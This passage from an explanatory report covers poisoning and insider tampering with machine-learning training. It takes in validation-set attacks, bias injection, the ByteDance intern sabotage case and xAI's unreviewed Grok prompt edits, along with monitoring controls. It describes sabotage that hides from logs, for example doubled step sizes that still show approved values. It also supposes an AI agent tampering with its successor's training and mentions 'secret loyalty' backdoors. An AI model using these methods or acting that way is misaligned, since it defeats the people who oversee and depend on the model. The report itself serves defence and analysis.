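The attack may be easier to detect than they suggest. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 50% would keep the model from being released, unless nobody knew what accuracy to expect. The rearrangement is also easy to see by checking each neuron separately. In an untampered layer with 784 inputs, as on MNIST, the average of one neuron's weights should be within a few times σ/28 of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. When all the negative weights are grouped together, the average for those neurons is about −0.8σ, which is about 22 times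 σ/28 below zero.

A subtler saboteur might target a model's robustness instead of its accuracy. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a limit on how easily a trained network can be fooled by manipulated inputs. This limit depends on the size of the starting weights, whose influence fades over more training epochs.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to kill neurons by changing only the order of the data. They chose which 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images came first, to push down one layer's weights. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, against 95.93% in the unmanipulated run. Choosing 50 images did less harm than choosing 20, and each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

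Adding data worked far better. Li and colleagues created 200 artificial images, all with the same label, designed to reproduce the gradients of a damaged network, and shuffled them into the training set. Accuracy after five epochs was 86% to 88% for most choices of label. Oddly, 2,000 such images spread over all ten labels did almost no lasting harm. Shuffling evidently doesn't prevent this kind of poisoning, although it does protect against a malicious order.

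### How automatic tuning chooses a model

Developers often let a search program choose the hyper-parameters, and it keeps the combination that scores best on the validation set. For the spam filter, five learning rates and four penalty strengths would give 20 combinations.

The best candidates often have nearly the same score. Suppose candidate A classifies 2,907 of the 3,000 validation messages correctly and candidate B classifies 2,901 correctly. An insider who wants B to be chosen flips the labels of four messages that A got right and B got wrong. A's score drops to 2,903 and B's rises to 2,905. The insider has changed only 0.13% of the validation set and none of the training data, and B was trained honestly and scores well on the clean test set. But B may have the weaker penalty, which would make it easier for an accomplice to poison.

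### Hijacking the choice

In *Moshi Moshi?*, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first attack on model selection. The attacker wants the search program to pick a model that is less accurate, runs more slowly or uses more energy. The attacker could be a cloud provider that earns more when its customers' models use more computing power. The attacker can alter the validation set, but not the training data, the code or the scoring rule.

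The attacker trains a generator to produce artificial validation examples on which the unwanted models have a high loss, so that the harmful model looks better and is selected. The attacker can train the generator against the candidate models themselves. If they know only the candidates' designs and the data, they can train their own copies to use instead, which worked about as well.

Across three tasks, the attack succeeded in 75.42% of cases on average, but Petrucci and colleagues count any increase in the property the attacker wanted as a success, however small. The table shows the size of the effect when the attacker had the trained candidates and replaced the whole validation set. Each column is a separate attack, and a value of 1 means no change from the honest choice.

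| Task | Candidates | Loss | Prediction time | Estimated energy | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 180 | × 21.3 | × 3.8 | × 1.24 | × 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 42 | × 1.12 | × 0.77 | × 1.01 | × 1.03 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 16 | × 4.1 | × 0.80 | not measured | × 0.63 |

Several attacks backfired. On CIFAR-10 and Speech Commands, the attack meant to slow the system produced a faster model. The 83% average increase in prediction time that the paper highlights comes entirely from MNIST.

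The attack behind the MNIST result is also easier to detect than it looks. All four attacks on MNIST ended with the same model, so the one that took 3.8 times as long also had 21 times the loss. A clean test set would have exposed it immediately, and so would looking at the validation set, because the artificial images looked little or nothing like digits. Petrucci and colleagues suggest that existing detectors of manipulated inputs might catch such examples, but they didn't test any detectors.

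The attack shows that a validation set needs the same protection as training data. For the two image tasks, replacing only part of the set often worked about as well as replacing all of it, and the four flipped labels in the spam example would not look strange to someone inspecting the data. Hashing the validation set before tuning and checking the hash afterwards would reveal either change.

### Poisoning a model that tunes itself

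Retuning the regularisation strength λ after the data changes can offset some of the effect of poisoning, so experiments that keep λ fixed may overstate the damage.

Consider ridge regression with two unrelated features. The first is useful, with Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 80 in the honest data. The second is a rare word that says nothing about the label, with Σx² = 1 and Σxy = 0. Without a penalty the weights are 0.8 and 0, which is ideal. Now the attacker adds one record that contains only the rare word, with x = 3 and y = 10. The second weight becomes 30 / (10 + λ), and the extra squared error on honest data is

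> 100 × (w₁ − 0.8)² + w₂²

If λ stays at 0, the weights are 0.8 and 3, and the extra error is 9. A program that tunes λ on clean validation data would raise it to about 15, which would change the weights to about 0.7 and 1.2 and reduce the extra error to about 2.5. An experiment that keeps λ fixed at 0 would therefore overstate the damage more than threefold.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this response into the two-level problem. In the notation used earlier, with V as the trusted validation set, it becomes

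> Developer chooses λ to minimise L(V, θ*), while the attacker chooses Dₚ to maximise it
>
> θ* = the θ that minimises 𝓛(D ∪ Dₚ, θ, λ)

They assumed a worst case in which the attacker knows everything, including V. They tested logistic regression with λ fixed too high, too low, and at the value that had worked best on clean data. Under attack, the error rose sharply with that last value too. With a learned λ, the model was nearly as accurate as an unpenalised one on clean data, and about as resistant as a strongly penalised one under heavy poisoning.

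However, retuning offset the poison only up to a point, because the learned λ eventually levelled off as the share of poison grew. A larger validation set didn't always help either, since the attacker in these tests could study it too.

The protection also depends on the validation data being free of tampering. Cross-validation, a common alternative to a separate validation set, repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for scoring, so the validation data contains poison as well. An insider who can edit a separate validation set, as in Petrucci and colleagues' attack, could bring λ back down when the model needs a stronger penalty.

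## How can tampering bias a model against a group?

The spam filter that blocked minority-language mail was biased against a group. An attacker can create this kind of bias by changing the training data, the hyper-parameters or the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions.

### Two measures of unfairness

Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The table gives invented results for an untampered model and for one that someone has biased against the minority. The majority's results are the same under both.

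| | Majority | Minority, honest model | Minority, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 540 (90%) | 54 (90%) | 30 (50%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 60 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Approval rate | 66.7% | 62% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 86% | 66% |

The approval-rate gap, or statistical parity difference, compares all members of the two groups:

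> approval-rate gap = |P(approved, given majority) − P(approved, given minority)|

The error-rate gap, or equal opportunity difference, looks only at people who deserve approval:

> error-rate gap = |P(approved, given majority and would repay) − P(approved, given minority and would repay)|

This equals the gap in wrongful refusals. In the example, the bias raises the approval-rate gap from 4.7 to 32.7 percentage points and the error-rate gap from 0 to 40. The two measures can differ even for a perfect model, which would have no error-rate gap but a 6.7-point approval-rate gap because fewer minority applicants would repay. Some researchers also measure the error-rate gap among people who would default, then use either the average or the larger of the two error-rate gaps.

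Overall accuracy falls only from 86.6% to 84.6%. If accuracy for everyone else stays the same, the drop in overall accuracy is the group's share of the population times the drop in the group's own accuracy, here 10% × 20 points = 2 points. If the group made up 2% of applicants, the same 20-point drop would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

### Poisoning aimed at fairness

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) adapts the two-level poisoning problem to bias a model against a group. The attacker takes a validation set, labels every disadvantaged person "favourable" and every advantaged person "unfavourable", and looks for poison that maximises the model's loss on those labels. The labels are the reverse of what the attacker wants, so a model that gets them all wrong is as unfair as possible.

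The tests used synthetic data and COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 offenders in Florida, where the model predicts who will be rearrested within two years. The gaps widened as the amount of poison grew, while accuracy fell more modestly. An ordinary attack on accuracy widened the gaps much less. When the attacker had to prepare the poison on a stand-in model, the results became erratic above about 20% poison, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

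On the synthetic data, wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group fell, but the gap between the groups grew because the advantaged group received many more undeserved favourable predictions. Checking only the disadvantaged group's refusals would therefore have missed the attack.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler method called anchoring. The attacker picks a person from the disadvantaged group with a favourable label and adds near-copies from the same group with the unfavourable label, then does the reverse for a person from the advantaged group. The added records shift the decision boundary in opposite directions for the two groups. A second method adjusts the poisoned records step by step to strengthen the link between group membership and the model's score. This method widened the gaps between groups most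 in the paper's tests, which used COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, and grouped people by gender. Anchoring was subtler and usually reduced accuracy less.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) repeated the anchoring attack and compared it with their own, which adds records whose labels match group membership. For each attack, they generated 100 poisoned datasets and kept one, chosen for high accuracy, large gaps or a balance of the two. The table shows the changes on COMPAS in percentage points, with their error-rate gap defined as the larger of the two error gaps.

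| Attack | Model | Accuracy | Approval-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | Logistic regression | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| Anchoring, chosen for large gaps | Logistic regression | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Anchoring, chosen for large gaps | Decision tree | −1.7 | −5.7 | −3.6 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | Logistic regression | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | +77.5 |

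The first row is the most worrying, because few developers would investigate a loss of 0.3 points. But all these figures come from training sets with as many poisoned records as clean ones (ε = 50%), which few attackers could manage. Chan and Tong describe their attack as preserving accuracy, but at this level of poisoning it lowered accuracy by about 30 points, which any test would reveal.

Training a model to be fair doesn't remove the problem, because the training program checks fairness on data that includes the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021), a model trained on COMPAS under a strict limit on error gaps between groups was 94.8% accurate, with a gap of 8.2 points. After the attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, accuracy fell to 89.7% and the gap grew to 20.7 points.

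Poisoned training data can also bias a language model by making it refuse prompts involving a chosen group while answering the same prompts for others. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a model whose training data was 2% poisoned refused 68% of the targeted prompts, about 66 percentage points more than for other groups. It scored close to unpoisoned models on ordinary safety tests.

### Poisoning a small group

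An attacker who only wants to harm a small group needs far less poisoned data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can add records to the training set but can't see it, and who has similar data to practise on. The attacker trains a model on that similar data, sorts its records into 100 clusters so that the model represents the records in each cluster similarly, and adds records from one cluster to the training set with a false label.

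The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters when the attacker added about as many false records as the cluster had true ones.

| Task | Clean records | Poisoned records | ε | Accuracy lost in the cluster | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects in photographs) | 25,000 | 181 | 0.7% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace (gender from faces) | 7,000 | 38 | 0.5% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
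| IMDB (opinion in film reviews) | 12,500 | 136 | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, such a cluster is about 0.7% of the data, so errors within it lower overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Incidental errors outside the cluster lower accuracy more.

These clusters are whichever groups were easiest to attack, and most don't correspond to a social group. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked groups defined by education, race and gender in US census data, where the model predicts income. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added two false records for each true one. When the attacker added one false record for each true one, the five worst-hit demographic groups lost an average of 21 percentage points of accuracy, while the five worst-hit clusters lost 34.

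Small groups are vulnerable because a few false records can match the true ones in number. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if an algorithm decides separately for each group, an attacker can defeat it by adding no more records than an average-sized group contains. The algorithm can't tell from the data alone which half is false, though a person with carefully checked examples from the group could. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) shows that no algorithm can remove all the extra unfairness caused by corrupted data, and that the unavoidable part is inversely proportional to how common the rarer group is. It is ten times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the population as for one that makes up 50%.

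### Settings that widen the gaps

Hyper-parameters can also widen gaps between groups even when the data is clean. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that searches for the fairest and most biased settings whose accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the default. The paper tests it on five kinds of model. The table shows the smallest and largest error-rate gaps between men and women among settings within one percentage point of the best accuracy found.

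| Model | Census income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.1–23.0% | 0.0–5.9% |
| Random forest | 7.5–23.0% | 0.0–5.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0.0–17.7% | 0.0–3.9% |
| Decision tree | 5.5–18.1% | 0.0–4.9% |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.0–13.7% | 0.0–0.8% |

The COMPAS models were up to 97% accurate, which left little room for gaps. The search also picked its settings on the same data it used to measure the gaps, so the most extreme gaps are partly due to chance.

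In random forests and decision trees, two settings affected bias on all four datasets. One limits how many features the program may consider at each split, and tight limits made random forests more biased. The other sets the minimum size of a leaf, the final group of records that share a prediction. If a leaf must hold 100 records and only 20 people share an unusual history, the tree has to group them with at least 80 others, whose outcomes then largely decide the prediction.

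Other models had no such reliable settings. For support vector machines, how much the settings mattered depended largely on the task. For logistic regression, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that the solver, the routine that fits the weights, often separated fair settings from biased ones. But *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) concludes that no hyper-parameter of logistic regression affects fairness systematically, because the ranking changes with the causal relationships in the data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of optimiser had clearer effects than other settings, though these effects varied by dataset. Changing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 hardly affected overall performance but slightly changed the gaps between groups, in no consistent direction.

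An insider therefore can't rely on a recipe and would have to search for biased settings on the victim's own data. This need not take long, since Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues usually found much fairer settings within six minutes, and searching for biased ones only requires reversing the goal.

### Why a penalty hits rare patterns hardest

Ridge regression shows how a single number can disadvantage a small group. Suppose a feature is present (x = 1) in n records, overlaps with no other feature, and raises the outcome by exactly 1. The earlier formula, w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), then becomes

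> w = n / (n + λ)

The true effect is 1, so w is the share of it that the model learns.

| Penalty λ | Pattern in 1,000 records | Pattern in 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 83.3% | 9.1% |

The common pattern might be a mortgage paid on time, and the rare one might be membership in a savings club used mainly by a minority. Both predict repayment equally well. Raising λ from 2 to 20 barely affects people with mortgages, but club members lose almost half the credit the model had given them for membership. The squared error from this shrinkage is 0.25 for each club member but averages 0.005 over all 1,020 people. An insider could defend the change as a security measure, since a stronger penalty also limits the influence of a few poisoned records.

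*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models. Stronger weight decay, a penalty of the same kind, disproportionately harmed the prediction of rare tokens, while the average loss remained largely unchanged. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), however, strengthening a different penalty, on the model's internal representation, raised accuracy for minority groups and lowered it for majorities.

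*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that a privacy method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise did not consistently widen gaps between groups across measures, even though clipping might be expected to reduce the influence of unusual people. Where gaps did appear, retuning the hyper-parameters did not reliably fix them.

### Class weights and decision thresholds

A class weight multiplies the loss on every example of one class. Lenders have a good reason to use one, because a default may cost more than a lost customer. A decision threshold is the score above which the system acts, such as a 50% chance of repayment. The two settings can have the same effect. If p is the true probability of repayment and the training program counts each default v times, an ideal model outputs

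> p′ = p / (p + v × (1 − p))

With v = 2, p′ exceeds 50% only when p exceeds two thirds, so doubling the weight on defaults has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 67%.

Neither setting mentions a group, but either can harm one. Suppose the lender knows less about minority applicants, so their scores lie closer to the middle:

| Applicants | True chance of repayment | Threshold 50% | Threshold 67% |
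|---|---|---|---|
| 600 majority | 90% | Approved | Approved |
| 300 majority | 20% | Refused | Refused |
| 60 minority | 60% | Approved | Refused |
| 40 minority | 40% | Refused | Refused |

The higher threshold cuts the minority's approval rate from 60% to zero and leaves the majority's at 66.7%. Overall accuracy falls only from 84% to 82.8%, because 24 of the 60 newly refused applicants would have defaulted.

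Many programs also accept a weight for each record, which allows a more direct attack. In the savings-club example with λ = 20, giving the 20 club records a weight of 0.25 makes them count as 5, so the pattern keeps 5/25 = 20% of its effect instead of 50%. Some lenders might also apply separate rules to each group's decisions after training to make the outcomes fairer. Someone who can edit those rules can make the outcomes less fair without changing the model, and the training logs would not record the edit.

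### Why intent is hard to show

A large gap between groups is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary development produces such gaps too. On the German credit data, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found a 17.1% error-rate gap between men and women in logistic regression with the library's default settings. Other settings reduced it to 0.6% with slightly better accuracy. The configuration file would be the same whether a developer kept the defaults or an insider chose them because they produced a biased model.

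Data that nobody has tampered with can have the same faults as poisoned data. The savings club may appear in only 20 records because few members applied, or because someone deleted the rest. Solans and colleagues note that annotators can make systematic mistakes about people of a certain skin colour, which would look much like a label-flipping attack on that group.

Chance can also produce gaps between groups. If the lender's untampered model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, the approval rate in a sample of 60 from the minority has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so an apparent gap of 7 points may be due to chance. Group gaps also vary between training runs. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced much of this variation to the random order of the training data. They could control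 a group's accuracy by changing the order in a single epoch, with negligible effect on overall performance. An insider could do the same and claim that the order was random.

An attacker's motive may not be obvious. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that some attackers would bias a government agency's model to discredit the agency. Such attackers would want people to notice the gap between groups. Group-level metrics can reveal the gap, but they don't identify its cause. An investigator could retrain the model several times with the approved data and settings and check whether the original gap falls outside the range those runs produce. This would expose a later edit, but not manipulation by an insider who had chosen the approved settings.

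## What have insiders done to AI systems, and which controls limit them?

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for disrupting the training of AI models. This is the best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training, and it is still in dispute. In 2025 the AI company xAI twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, though those changes affected a finished model and not its training.

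### ByteDance, 2024

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, after posts about the case had spread on Chinese social media. ByteDance said the intern had worked in its commercial technology team and had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks, but had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

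The posts made much larger claims. Some put the damage at up to $10 million, a figure repeated in Rogelberg's headline, and others described an attack on 8,000 of the chips used for training. ByteDance called claims of this size "seriously exaggerated". ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes people who said they were former co-workers and accused the intern of attacking the team's code for two months and harming nearly 30 employees.

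According to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, ByteDance issued a notice on 5 November accusing the intern of tampering with code in June and July to disrupt training, reportedly out of frustration over how the team shared its resources. ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in losses, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. An unnamed insider cited in a South China Morning Post report on the lawsuit said the intern had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing.

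The court ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The site also reported that Tian had to forfeit his intern wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals those wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026.

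In a podcast that month, Tian said he had used a program written by GPT to freeze or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. He admitted that his response was wrong but rejected the word "poisoning".

Several former colleagues, writing under their own names, published a very different account. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises it. They say the sabotage began in March 2024 and lasted until the end of July. The first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project, where they say Tian added noise to the weights of a text-processing model that the project used. They say he then moved on to Goku, a larger video project, and made several changes to its training software:

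- The optimiser moved the parameters in the direction that increased the loss.
- Each step was twice as large as it should have been, while the logs showed normal values.
- The program shuffled the data according to the current time, so nobody could replay a faulty run.
- Now and then one machine skipped its synchronisation with the others, and the whole job froze.

Doubling the step can make training diverge while the log still shows the approved learning rate. In the one-parameter model with a curvature of 10, training is stable at learning rates below 0.2. If the approved rate is 0.11, each step multiplies the error by −0.1, so the error shrinks quickly. Doubling the step changes the multiplier to −1.2, so the error grows by 20% at every step. A developer who sees 0.11 in the log would look for the fault elsewhere.

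The former colleagues say they found the cause by chance. On 30 July they noticed that someone had altered the data-loading code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the training framework. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine, and the next day they found what looked like sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. They also say Tian had taken part in the meetings about what was going wrong.

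These remain one side's allegations. 凤凰网科技 checked the GitHub profiles of three people who signed the document and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. This supports their claim to have been there, but doesn't confirm every detail of their account. The judgment for breach of contract doesn't establish whether the allegations are true either, because what Tian admits is enough to explain it.

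The two accounts describe different kinds of attack. Stopping someone's program attacks availability, whereas reversing the optimiser or adding noise to weights attacks integrity. Neither account involves a corrupted model reaching the public. The attacks wasted computing time and, if the former colleagues are right, months of work by people who thought they had a bug.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

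In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. xAI then announced that someone had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's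 answers around the clock.

Neither incident was data poisoning or tampering with training, because a system prompt is text given to a finished model and changing it doesn't alter the model's parameters. xAI could therefore fix the problem by restoring the old text, while a model trained on tampered data stays faulty until someone retrains or replaces it. The May change was also easy to notice because it affected replies on many subjects. A change that affected answers on only one rare subject could have stayed in place much longer. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders spot such changes, but only if the company runs the version it publishes, which they can't verify.

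### Weak points in training systems

Outsiders who steal an employee's credentials can do much of what the employee can. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on training systems that IBM's X-Force Red carried out for companies that hired it to test their security. All the attacks relied on valid credentials. People had left passwords and access keys in shared files, in the settings of rented machines and in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. The testers could often use one set of credentials to get another.

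Training machines commonly fetch the latest code from a shared repository and run it automatically. Someone with permission only to edit the repository can therefore take control of the machine and access its data and passwords. The storage for finished models was another weak point, because an account with write access could replace a model. Hawkins calls this model poisoning, but in these tests the replacement file contained commands that took over the server and was not meant to change the model's answers.

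Hawkins gives no figures for how many clients had each weakness. He mostly recommends applying ordinary security practices to staff who are often not held to them. He advises companies to protect the accounts of staff who train models as carefully as those of database administrators, and to check stored models for tampering. He also proposes an alarm for any account that lists the stored models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. This should work better against a stolen account than against an insider, whose job may involve all three steps.

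### What the controls would have done

Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their work requires. The former colleagues say that Tian's scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files and then restored the files' original dates, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026). Tian said that the other intern had administrator rights, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). On both accounts, interns could interfere with each other's runs. Read-only copies of the shared software and weights, and separate accounts without access to other people's jobs, would have blocked most of what either side describes. Least privilege does much less against someone who sabotages a run they are in charge of.

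For those runs, a company can require a second person to approve any change to data or settings before it takes effect. A reviewer who looked only at the configuration file would have missed the alleged doubling of the step, because the file still contained the approved number. Preventing the change would also have required blocking unapproved software from running on the machines. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but someone got around it. A technical block on unreviewed prompts would have been harder to circumvent than a rule for employees.

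The second person who reviews a change also has to understand it. In the fine-tuning experiment with Llama-2-7b-Chat, raising the learning rate alone roughly doubled the share of highly harmful answers. Most reviewers would probably approve such an edit as routine tuning. They would be more likely to spot the problem if each request included a reason and the results of a short comparison run, including safety tests.

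A company can also separate the people who train models from those who evaluate them. An insider who trains the spam filter then can't flip four validation labels to get the weaker candidate chosen. In the ByteDance dispute, the former colleagues allege that Tian showed the team a demonstration of an image model he was responsible for, but that the demonstration actually ran PixArt, a publicly available model. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published them. Evaluators who loaded the trained model from storage themselves would have detected such a swap. At xAI, a separate team that tried the new prompt on a few dozen ordinary questions would probably have noticed the answers about South Africa.

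Logs that the trainer can't edit make it easier to establish who did what, though they don't prevent tampering. If someone resets the dates on altered files, a copy of the access records on a separate server still shows the original times. Such records might also have settled whether Tian interfered five times in ten days or for more than four months. The logs have to record what the machine did, because a sabotaged program can write false values to its own log. Somebody also has to read them. The login records that pointed to Tian helped only after a colleague had found the altered code by chance.

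### When the insider is in charge

These controls depend on someone more senior wanting them to work. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives at the companies building the most advanced AI deserve particular scrutiny, because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as legitimate business and influence the people who review them. An executive might want to give a model a "secret loyalty", which would make it serve one person's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat to AI integrity. They thought the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for a secret loyalty, but that later models might soon have them.

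Their evidence about executives comes from other industries, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the frauds at Enron and Theranos. Those cases show that leaders can corrupt a company's internal checks, but not how likely anyone is to do so with an AI model. The argument about access is stronger. An executive who can dismiss both approvers can defeat two-person approval, so at least one approver and one copy of the logs would have to be outside that executive's control.

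Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the data and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning the data for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, mostly requires inside access because most of that data is private. They think such attacks may succeed more often than poisoning text on the web, partly because the data is probably checked less. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write poison that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest dividing the filters among teams so that few people know the whole system, though they admit that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in those few. Another suggestion is to plant known malicious examples now and then to check whether the filters still catch them.

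AI agents could also be insider attackers. Companies already use models to write code, and a model with its own goals could use that access to tamper with its successor's training. Least privilege and independent approval apply to AI agents as much as to employees, but approval from another copy of the same model provides little protection.

The law may deter human insiders, but its coverage is not entirely clear. Banerjee and Aarne note that US espionage law covers employees who work for a foreign government, but they know of no court case that has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company granted.

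### The duty in EU law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The noise allegedly added to LlamaGen's text-processing weights would fit the Act's description of model poisoning.

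The article doesn't mention hyper-parameters. Its general requirement is resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously include employees, although its sentence on poisoning isn't limited to third parties. The article applies only to high-risk uses. A model that assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, but an ordinary spam filter does not. The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered research runs like ByteDance's even inside the EU.

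As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check whether that amendment is in force before relying on the original dates.

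## What do distribution and drift monitors measure?

A distribution monitor compares new data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ too much, whatever the cause. Developers built most tools for detecting changes in data to catch ordinary ones, such as changing customers, aging sensors, and new spam tactics.

A bank may have to wait 12 months to find out which borrowers default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks therefore use such monitors in the meantime to check whether current customers still resemble the ones in the training data.

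### Three kinds of change

Let X be a model's input and Y the correct label. The probability of seeing them together splits in two ways:

> P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, uses this to separate three kinds of drift.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Can it be detected without new labels? |
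|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | Yes |
| Label shift | The label frequencies, P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Indirectly |
| Concept drift | The relation, P(Y given X) | P(X) | No |

The spam filter undergoes covariate shift when more mail arrives in a minority language but the same messages still count as spam. Label shift occurs when spam grows from 50% to 70% of all mail but spam and legitimate mail each look as they did before. Suppose the filter flags 90% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. The share of mail it flags rises from 46% to 63.6%, so the provider can detect the increase in spam without labelling any messages. This inference fails if the spam has also changed.

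Concept drift is harder to detect. A phrase that once marked legitimate mail may now mark spam, although it appears just as often. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this as the basic limit of label-free methods, which can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs stay the same. Someone who flips stored labels changes that relation without changing the inputs. Real events often combine all three kinds of drift.

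### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins. It then compares each bin's share of the new data, pᵢ, with its share of the reference data, qᵢ:

> PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Growing and shrinking bins both add a positive amount. Suppose the provider divides its reference messages into four equal bins by the age of the sender's domain, and the shares in new mail are 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. The two middle bins add nothing, so

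> PSI = (0.20 − 0.25) × ln(0.20 / 0.25) + (0.30 − 0.25) × ln(0.30 / 0.25) = 0.0112 + 0.0091 ≈ 0.02

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a large one. The example is therefore far below the usual alarm level. Sources differ on these thresholds, though. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

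The main problem with a fixed level is that it ignores how much data there is. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on an earlier result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If nothing has changed, n reference records and m new ones in r bins give

> (n × m) / (n + m) × PSI ~ χ² with r − 1 degrees of freedom

With four bins, the left-hand side exceeds 7.81 by chance only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.02 is therefore statistically significant once each sample has about 771 records. With only 100 records in each, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about 17% of the time. The customary level can therefore miss significant shifts in large samples and too often flags chance differences in small ones.

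Ba also warns against a simpler formula, m × PSI, which is correct only when the reference sample is so large that its random error doesn't matter. In simulations with five bins and two equal samples, the simpler formula raised false alarms about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

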